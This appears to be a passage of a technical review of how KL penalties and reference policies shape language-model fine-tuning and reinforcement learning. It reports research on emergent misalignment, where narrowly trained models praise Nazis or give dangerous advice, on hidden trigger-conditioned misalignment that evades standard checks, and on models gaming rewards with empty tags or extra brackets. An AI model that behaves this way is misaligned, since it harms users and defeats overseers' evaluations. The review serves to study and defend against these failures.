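Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty still left one model's position on immigration almost unchanged, whichever side the comparisons favored. A weaker penalty allowed more change, so the penalty caused part of the persistence. DPO raised support by 53 points when the comparisons favored support, which was already common, but moved the model only partway when they favored opposition. SimPO, which has no reference policy, raised support by just 15 points. Its loss requires only a fixed margin between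 the two answers, and the push weakens once the model reaches it. Removing the reference therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will change more.

None of these experiments tracked factual errors through tuning. The odds formula implies that a KL penalty can preserve an error that labelers recognize, but a weak penalty won't correct the error if labelers make the same one.

The reward can also carry the original model's leanings. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, and train it without a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The same developer had trained two of them, one from each base, on the same comparisons. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing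 ever, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love".

In their own training runs, the difference narrowed early and then stopped shrinking, so longer training on the same data did not remove it. More data helped. With about 100,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models largely closed on the two kinds of values they measured, though models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another group's reward models, trained with an extra term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. This suggests that such terms make the starting model's leanings last longer, but the comparison was not controlled.

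Christian and colleagues conclude that changing the penalty addresses only half of the problem. In the tea example, suppose a reward model built from the same language model inherits its bias toward coffee and predicts that only 50% of people prefer tea. The reward gap is then zero, so training with a KL penalty leaves tea at 10% instead of raising it to 21%. Preference matching would raise it to 50%, which is still below the 70% of people who prefer tea.

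## Narrow fine-tuning: preventing broad misbehavior and blocking a new skill

Some of what a chatbot inherits from its starting model is worth protecting. A company that adapts a finished chatbot to legal work wants it to learn law and keep refusing to help with crimes. Further training can destroy such habits, even when the training examples are unrelated to them.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they showed users asking for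 insecure code for educational purposes.

The damage is broad but uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal representations to compare 822 test prompts with the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that the type of request matters more than the topic, so harmful behavior learned from medical tutoring spreads more readily to financial tutoring than to medical summaries.

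Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more prone to it.

### A penalty toward the original model

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models may not be able to tell from the data that this will happen. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, therefore tested defenses that a company could apply to every training run. One was a KL penalty toward the original model, which they presumed to be aligned. Training minimizes

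L(examples) + λ · KL(new model, original model)

where L is the usual loss for imitating example answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β did in earlier sections. The penalty is cheap because this kind of fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added weights. Switching them off gives back the original model, so there is no need to store a second one.

They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets of subtly harmful answers, consisting of insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked it eight general questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. The last two columns of the table show how often the model gave harmful answers in the subject it was trained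 on.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, λ = 0.1 | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every case. Incoherence also fell, from 11–23% of general answers to at most 2.3%, so the improvement didn't come from garbled answers, which don't count as misaligned. The penalty also reduced misalignment after legal training in a model with 32 billion parameters, from 40.83% to 5.83%.

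Each figure comes from a single run. For legal data with the penalty, Kaczér and colleagues report 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The reduction is far larger than the difference between those two figures.

The harmful answers in the trained subject stand in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so Kaczér and colleagues count losing them as a drawback. The next table shows the results at other strengths.

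| λ | Legal training: general questions | Legal training: legal questions | Code training: general questions | Code training: coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.29% | 22.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| 0.01 | 23.50% | 22.10% | 1.08% | 52.50% |
| 0.03 | 18.38% | 19.57% | 0.54% | 50.23% |
| 0.1 | 2.96% | 9.20% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.63% | 0.04% | 7.46% |

After training on code, λ = 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment and left the trained behavior almost intact. No value of λ did both after training on legal advice, probably because requests for legal advice resemble the general questions more than programming tasks do, which makes it harder to change the model's answers to one without changing its answers to the other.

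### A harmless skill the model could not learn

To test whether the penalty also blocks harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented OpSwap, an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In the first altered version, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 is 8 and 4 × 2 is 6. The second also swaps minus and divide, and the third rotates all four meanings. They compared OpSwap with two existing tasks: answering questions about texts in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers, and solving school math problems from GSM8K.

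| Task | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.82% | 37.00% | 48.20% |
| Plus and times swapped | 0% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Minus and divide also swapped | 1% | 34.30% | 1% |
| All four meanings rotated | 0% | 37.68% | 0% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.60% | 44.55% |
| GSM8K | 66.33% | 90.66% | 87.66% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the altered operators. It still did well in Faroese, although it had answered none of those questions correctly before training. The arithmetic and Faroese scores are from single runs. Kaczér and colleagues later repeated the Faroese test five times for several methods, and ordinary training averaged 40.68%. They did not repeat it with the KL penalty, so the apparent three-point gain comes from one run.

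The GSM8K scores are averages over three runs of a smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation and tested on 100 problems. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more, to 78.3% at a strength of 0.3 and to 61.3% at 1.0, which is worse than before training.

By the penalty's measure, learning Faroese is probably not a bigger change than learning a new meaning for a plus sign, though it may seem so. The answers to the Faroese questions are passages from the text the model is given, and the original model could already find and copy passages. With the altered operators, the model has to give answers that the original model would be unlikely to give.

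### Why the penalty treats harm and novelty alike

The KL divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities, not on whether a change is wanted or dangerous. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer to a swapped-operator problem 0.1% of the time, and a harmful piece of legal advice 10% of the time. Raising the arithmetic answer to 50% produces a divergence of 2.76 nats, while raising the harmful advice to 50% produces only 0.51, so the divergence is more than five times as large for the harmless change.

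Training also computes the penalty only on the fine-tuning examples, not on the general questions where the broad misalignment appears. The protection on general questions is a side effect of limiting how much the model changes on legal or medical questions, which is also where the customer wants it to change.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that a KL penalty pulled models back toward their original behavior whether fine-tuning had made them better or worse. They trained four models on harmless math and programming problems and measured 15 aspects of behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning improved 28 of the 60 measurements and worsened 30. When they added a KL penalty on two of the models, the average change shrank as the penalty grew stronger, from 4.68 percentage points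 without a penalty to 2.29 at a strength of 0.5.

The defense therefore protects an original model's flattery along with its refusals, just as a KL penalty preserves inherited preferences between answers.

It is less clear how much learning a given penalty blocks. Suppose the right swapped-operator answer is a single token, and the original model gives it a probability of one in a million. With λ at 0.1 and both parts of the loss averaged per token, the loss is lowest when the new model gives that answer a probability of about 69%. By the formula alone, the model should have learned something. Either training stopped well short of the optimum or the code scaled the penalty differently. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, a nominal strength of 0.1 reduced the average change by only a fifth, so the same nominal strength can have different effects in different projects. Kaczér and colleagues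 report only one strength for the arithmetic task, and a weaker penalty might have let the model learn it.

### Showing the model what to keep

Developers can instead mix harmless conversations into the fine-tuning data. These show the model how to answer general questions, while the customer's examples can still change everything else. Kaczér and colleagues took the conversations from WildGuardMix, a public collection of mostly synthetic conversations, and added 5% to each data set.

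They also tried choosing the conversations. They deliberately trained several misaligned models on other subjects, then measured how well these models and the original predicted each harmless answer. The score for an answer was

(misaligned models' average loss − original model's loss) / (original model's loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps unusually low losses from dominating the ranking. If the original's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would have to change a lot to give that answer. Many top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent on general questions, so the researchers filtered them out.

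The table averages the results for the 7-billion-parameter model over the four harmful data sets.

| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Harmful, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% random conversations | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 20% random conversations | 1.2% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
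| 5% chosen conversations | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Mixing conversations into the fine-tuning data gave about as much protection as the KL penalty without suppressing what the model was learning. The model also learned all three altered versions of arithmetic, scoring between 32% and 39% with chosen conversations. The main drawback was incoherence, which rose with the share of random conversations. Using chosen conversations instead prevented most of that increase, but answers were still incoherent ten times as often as with the KL penalty.

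The larger model needed more data. With 5% chosen conversations, an average of 4.5% of its general answers were misaligned, compared with 2.8% under the KL penalty. Adding half as much data again reduced the misaligned share to 0.3%. The larger model stayed much more coherent when the researchers replaced the collection's answers with ones the original model had written. This still falls back on the original model's behavior, but only on prompts the developers have picked.

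A newer variant mixes in examples of a model reporting on itself. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that these worked better than harmless conversations for GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

Mixing in harmless data can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they told it to write its answers into a Python template, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 25%. With 20% insecure code, the rate using the template was 22.3%.

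In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterward did not remove such triggers from models trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so models trained with one may have the same problem despite low misalignment scores on standard questions.

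### After the penalty ends

A penalty during training does not make the model resistant to later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026), which found that a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misbehavior takes a smaller change to a model's weights than misbehavior confined to one subject, and is also more stable. The penalty keeps the model from this easier solution only while it is applied. A company that controls all fine-tuning of its model can apply the penalty every time, but it loses that control once anyone can download the weights.

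*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that pick up a trait, such as a fondness for an animal, from another model's seemingly unrelated output. A temporary KL penalty, which weakened during training, was enough to keep a small model from acquiring the trait, and it largely preserved the model's math accuracy.

A more selective penalty also becomes less effective as training continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and identified 20 internal features that could switch misalignment on and off. They then penalized only changes in these features, and only in the harmful direction. Across six subjects, this removed 93% of the broad misalignment while reducing the trained behavior by about 4%. A KL penalty on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the trained behavior more for the same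 protection. But this result was for a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, apparently because the model came to rely on features the penalty did not cover.

Stopping training sooner may avoid some of this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. In their medical experiments, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Early stopping was less promising for the wider changes that Elcock and colleagues measured, many of which had already appeared by the time the model learned its task.

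## Reasoning models: removing, keeping or resetting the reference

In Kaczér and colleagues' arithmetic test, a penalty for departing from the original model kept a chatbot from learning a new meaning for the plus sign. The same kind of penalty hinders the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because developers want correct answers that the original model rarely gives. Developers also train these models on rewards that are harder to fool than a learned reward model. Since 2025, many have weakened the penalty, dropped it or updated the reference policy during training.

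### Rewards that a program can check

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks whose answers a program can check. A math answer gets a score of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. For code, the score is the fraction of tests it passes.

The researchers used GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each problem, here 16. Training encourages or discourages each answer according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

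The main reason to penalize drift from the reference model was that a learned reward model is reliable only for text like its training examples. A program that compares a final answer with the solution is just as accurate when the surrounding text is unusual. The penalty also requires the frozen reference model to process every answer in full, which takes a lot of computing time at scale, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

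In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on the same school math problems with both kinds of reward, once using a program as the checker and once using another language model as a judge that could see the true answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
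|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the program checked answers, the penalty didn't help, and it clearly hurt the smaller model. When the judge scored them, the larger model gave almost no right answers unless training included the penalty. The smaller model learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags. The researchers did not tune the strength of the penalty for these tests, so a weaker one might have done less harm.

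### Dropping the penalty

DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open training recipes from 2025, have no KL penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, count both among the successful recipes and note that they rely on clipping instead. Training reuses each batch of answers for several updates, and clipping removes the incentive to push a probability outside a set range during those updates. NVIDIA used a range based on DAPO's method, 0.8 to 1.4 times the probability under the policy that generated the batch.

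Clipping limits how far the policy moves in a single step, but not how far it drifts over many steps. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.4 with every batch, it is about 29 times as high after ten batches. Huang and colleagues add that clipping doesn't always keep even consecutive policies close together.

The argument for removing the penalty, as *Scaling Up RL* summarizes it, is that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. Verma (2026) notes in the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that DAPO reported beating DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a math competition with half the training steps. Besides removing the penalty, DAPO changed the clipping and the choice of problems, so this result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

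NVIDIA's researchers replied that the argument mostly applies to models fresh from pretraining. They started from a model that could already reason coherently and found a small penalty useful. This fits the baseline bootstrapping results, in which copying the baseline helped most when the baseline was already good.

### Keeping a very small penalty

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training a model on questions about spatial layout easily collapsed without a KL penalty. A β of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. The researchers suspected that this had to do with their particular task.

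NVIDIA used the same β. At that strength, a reward of 1 offsets 10,000 nats of drift, so the penalty barely affects which policy is optimal. It must help by making training more stable. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the penalty slowed entropy collapse, in which a model settles on a few kinds of output early in training and stops exploring. Sampling more randomly only delayed this collapse.

The form of the penalty may explain part of the effect. Shah and colleagues showed that in GRPO it acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so even a weak penalty pushes the model back when it is about to drop something the reference does often.

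The small penalty did not stop the spatial model from gaming its reward. Part of the reward was for putting observations between a pair of tags before answering, but the model sometimes left the tags empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its output with more empty tags. A program that reliably checks final answers can still be easy to fool about the rest of the output.

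### Moving the reference

As NVIDIA's training continued, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The researchers responded by resetting the reference policy to a recent copy of the model in training, which set the KL divergence back to zero. With each reset, they also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates. According to Huang and colleagues, reference resets were also used in training DeepSeekMath, a 2024 math model, and periodically in ProRL, another 2025 project.

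Training took eight runs. The first ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. The researchers then reset the reference and continued with the same settings in the second run, and the scores rose again. The third run added instruction-following tasks and continued until the model began repeating its answers without stopping. The researchers then penalized unfinished answers. When progress stalled again, they doubled the number of answers per problem and reset the reference twice more. The last run allowed longer answers.

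The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 percentage points on math, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The second run is the best evidence for resets, since the settings stayed the same. But the reset also cleared the optimizer, and the paper describes no comparison run that continued without a reset.

*FABSVer* (2026) describes the same symptoms in another math model. Late in training, the reward rose slowly and the KL divergence barely changed, which suggested that the fixed reference was limiting the model's improvement. The paper describes a reset as releasing the KL budget, because the policy can then move away from the reference again.

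Developers of open models have not settled on one practice. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2025 recipe for Olmo has no KL penalty, while DeepSeek-R1's resets the reference periodically. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 was also trained without a penalty. Kimi K1.5 and K2 use the current policy as the reference in each round. Their method has no separate KL term, but it restrains change in a similar way by training the model so that β times the log of the probability ratio between the new and old policies matches the reward minus its average. Of the methods published in 2026, OAPL and KARL replace the reference from time to time, and EMA Policy Gradient uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference.

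### How the best answer can become rarer

Audrey Huang, who also led the earlier work on chi-squared penalties, and her colleagues offer a theory of why resets help. It uses response coverage, which for a policy π is

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(best responses)

Response coverage is measured by the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so a lower number means better coverage. Unlike data coverage, which describes a fixed set of records, response coverage is a property of the model and changes during training.

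Their example has one prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response scores 1, and the original model gives it a probability of 1/16, so C is 16. The second-best response scores 0.8 and has a probability of 1/3. The other 100 responses score 0 and share the remaining probability.

REINFORCE, the simple method on which GRPO builds, keeps a score for each response and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With a learning rate of 1 and no penalty, each step changes a response's score by

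π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

The average reward starts at 0.33, so the best response's score rises by 0.0625 × 0.67, or 0.04, and the runner-up's by 0.333 × 0.47, or 0.16. The runner-up gains almost four times as much because the model already produces it more often. This step raises the average reward from 0.329 to 0.356 but lowers the probability of the best response from 6.25% to 6.16%.

The best response keeps getting less likely, which also shrinks its effect on training. Eventually the model gives the second-best response nearly every time, and the average reward stays near 0.8 for a long time. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

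A penalty toward the original model acts too late to keep the best response from becoming rare. The penalty's weight, β, can be at most about 0.04 if the optimum is to come within 0.01 of the maximum reward. At that weight, if the best response becomes 100 times rarer than it was in the original model, the penalty adds only about 0.2 to its reward, and the update multiplies this bonus by the response's tiny probability. A stronger penalty would act sooner, but it would also keep the final policy far from the best one.

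Huang and colleagues proved that the delay can be exponential. In their worst case, the original model gives the best response one time in six, and the second-best response earns almost as much reward. To bring the final shortfall to at most 0.0001, the model must first pass through a stage where it gives the best response less than once in ten billion tries. Training takes at least 57 billion steps, while sampling from the original model would find the best response in six tries on average.

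Little is at stake in that case, because a policy that always gives the runner-up loses only 0.0003. In the illustration, where giving the runner-up loses 0.2, the penalized method did reach a reward of 0.99, after 7,364 steps.

This kind of collapse also requires partial credit, such as a reward for code that passes some of its tests or for a wrong answer in the right format. If every response earns either 0 or 1, each REINFORCE step raises the score the model gives to every right response and lowers the score it gives to every wrong one, so right responses can't become rarer in this simple model. A real model, however, uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to answer one problem can make it worse at another.

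### A strong penalty and a moving reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy combines a strong penalty with frequent resets. In the illustration they set β to 1.28. With a fixed reference, the optimum at that strength gives the best response only 10% of the time. Resets make this policy the new reference and repeat the process. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

π(y) proportional to π_original(y) · exp( k · r(y) / β )

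| Rounds | Best response | Runner-up | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 27% | 67% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 81% | 19% | 0.96 |
| 30 | 95% | 5% | 0.99 |

The best response becomes more likely in every round. In the experiment, the reward reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps (about 29 rounds) when each round had 100 steps, and after 520 steps when each round had ten.

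The general theorem allows for rounds that end slightly short of their optimum. It limits the final shortfall to β · ln(2C) / T after T rounds, where C is the original model's response coverage. It also ensures that for most prompts, the model always gives a best response at least half as often as the original did. The full proofs, which count the samples and training steps, cover only models that learn new weights for fixed features. They also treat each response as a single choice, while real responses are long sequences of tokens.

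Ackermann and colleagues derived the same formula and concluded that k rounds with strength β have the same optimum as a single round with strength β/k. Thirty rounds at 1.28 are therefore equivalent to one penalty of 0.043 toward the original model, almost exactly the strength that took 7,364 steps. Resets led to the same optimum in less time.

### Resets with a reward that can be fooled

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets protect against a faulty reward better than a weaker penalty does, so the path training takes matters as well as where it ends up. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model for training and treating a larger gold model as the truth. In the runs with resets, they replaced the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

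| Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, none of the fixed penalties tested matched resets. Another experiment kept the original reference and reduced the penalty to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on, which gives each round the same optimum as resets do. This schedule did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. At equal proxy reward, the policy with resets had the higher gold score.

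Their explanation is that a reward model's errors often form narrow peaks, where a small change in the text changes the score sharply. The gradient was large early in each round and shrank after the reward leveled off. The policy then settled in a flatter region, where the reward model became more accurate, and the next round started from there. This would explain why longer rounds worked better here, while ten-step rounds were fastest in Huang and colleagues' example, where the reward was exact. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have, so the evidence comes mostly from the experiments.

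Resets did less well on a second task, general instruction following, where GPT-4.1 Nano judged the results. They scored slightly higher than a fixed penalty for the smallest of three models (17.4% against 16.9%) but lower for the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%).

Gradient regularization, which directly penalizes the size of the gradient and uses no reference policy, did best for all three, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. On the school math problems with a language model as judge, it raised the larger model's accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the protection they seek from an existing policy without training against one, although this method could still go wrong if the reward model has a broad, flat error.

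### The original model as an editor

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the original model but use it to correct the new model's responses. Given the prompt and a response, it writes a corrected version with as few changes as possible, and training then teaches the new model to produce that version. If the original model finds nothing wrong, it copies the response, so training does little to discourage a good response, however unusual it is.

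On chat and coding tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward leveled off early under a fixed KL penalty. Without a constraint, it rose and then collapsed. With the editor, it kept rising while the model moved steadily further from the original. On four coding benchmarks with another model, the method beat DAPO by an average of 30.8% (relative).

The original model's corrections sometimes make a response worse, and this happens more often as the new model improves. Ma and colleagues therefore discard any correction that doesn't earn a higher reward than the response it would replace. This works well when the reward is accurate. But if the new model has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, a correction that removes the exploit will earn less and be discarded, so the method can repair broken text but not a successful exploit.

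### What a reset does to faults

Verma advises against refreshing the reference because doing so weakens the link to the original model. The handbook recommends keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training sooner. This advice comes from one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, but the arithmetic supports the concern.

In the example with 102 responses, the policy never ends a round more than 0.054 nats from that round's reference, and the drifts of all 30 rounds add up to only about 0.25 nats. The final policy is still 2.5 nats from the original model, because KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the total divergence. A penalty that keeps the drift small in every round therefore doesn't limit how far the policy ends up from the original model.

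Each round also compounds the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a one-in-a-million disaster a reward of 1 and everything else 0. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the optimal policy produces the disaster about three times in a million responses, however long training lasts. With resets, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 per round. The disaster occurs in 2% of responses after ten rounds and in more than half after 14.

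A reset can also make a fault harder to remove. For example, a model might originally flatter users in 1% of its replies, until a faulty reward raises this to 50%. The developers then correct the reward so that it is neutral about flattery. The optimum returns to 1% if they kept the original reference, but stays at 50% if they reset the reference before correcting the reward, because the penalty is then measured from the flattering model.

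NVIDIA's researchers reset the reference particularly when validation scores had fallen or stopped improving. But a fall in scores may also mean the model has just learned something bad, so the new reference should be a copy of the model from before the decline.

DeepSeekMath followed a more cautious rule. According to Huang and colleagues, it reset the reference to the current policy when it retrained the reward model. If the new reward data include that policy's own responses, the developers have some evidence about the policy before they start falling back on it.

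Resets can also hide drift. Verma treats a sudden rise in the KL divergence from the reference as an early warning of reward hacking, but every reset returns that measurement to zero. Developers can still measure the distance from the original model without penalizing it, as Ma and colleagues did. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) compares training methods by their drift from one fixed model, because limits on single steps depend on the path training takes.

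A poor fixed reference can hold a model back, but it can be improved without a reset. In work on image generators, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that a penalty toward the plain original model could pull images toward low quality. The paper's method keeps the reference fixed but adds guidance, a standard technique for making images follow their prompts more closely. The policy stays tied to the original model without having to imitate its lower-quality unguided images.

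### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable rewards teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do, an effect they call sharpening. The answer affects how many of the original model's limits remain after training, even without a penalty for departing from that model.

The usual test compares how many problems the original and trained models solve with one attempt and with many. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It solves 5% of the problems with one attempt and 99% with 100. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest would solve 12 times as many as the original with one attempt, but fewer with 100.

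In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original models solved more with many. Another 2025 paper, by Zhao and colleagues, concluded that this kind of training amplifies behavior learned in pretraining. Verma agrees in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

Ackermann and colleagues saw a related change in a model trained on harder math problems without a penalty. They grouped the problems by how often the original model solved them. In the first 250 steps, accuracy rose in every group. Over the next 750, it rose only in the easiest group, from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy in the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Training had begun to favor problems the model already solved well, though the hardest group still finished above its starting point of 11.7%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest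 group reached 16.2%.

By contrast, NVIDIA's ProRL project reported success on some tasks where the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. ProRL's long training and resets may explain part of the difference. The 54.8-point gain on logic puzzles in *Scaling Up RL* is consistent with new ability, but it was measured on single attempts, so sharpening could also have produced it. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models learned new skills by combining ones they already had.

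Sharpening ties a model to its existing behavior through sampling, because a model trained on its own answers can learn only from answers it gives. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, about one in 62,500 groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. Removing the KL penalty doesn't change this. Resetting the reference doesn't create missing answers either, because each round multiplies existing probabilities.

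Dropping the penalty for departing from the reference model can even narrow the range of methods the model uses. REINFORCE strengthens each correct response in proportion to its current probability, so if two methods are equally correct, the more common one gains faster. The other may then become too rare for training to recover it when a later problem requires it.

Combining skills is one way past the original model's limits. If a solution needs two steps and the model takes each 1% of the time, the full solution appears once in 10,000 attempts. Training on easier problems that need only one of the steps could raise each to 50%, which would make the full solution appear in a quarter of attempts. Huang and colleagues cite two theoretical papers from 2026 that support this approach. One proves that training in stages can take exponentially fewer samples than training on the hard problem directly,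 and the other shows that a mixture of difficulties can help a model progress from easy problems to hard ones.
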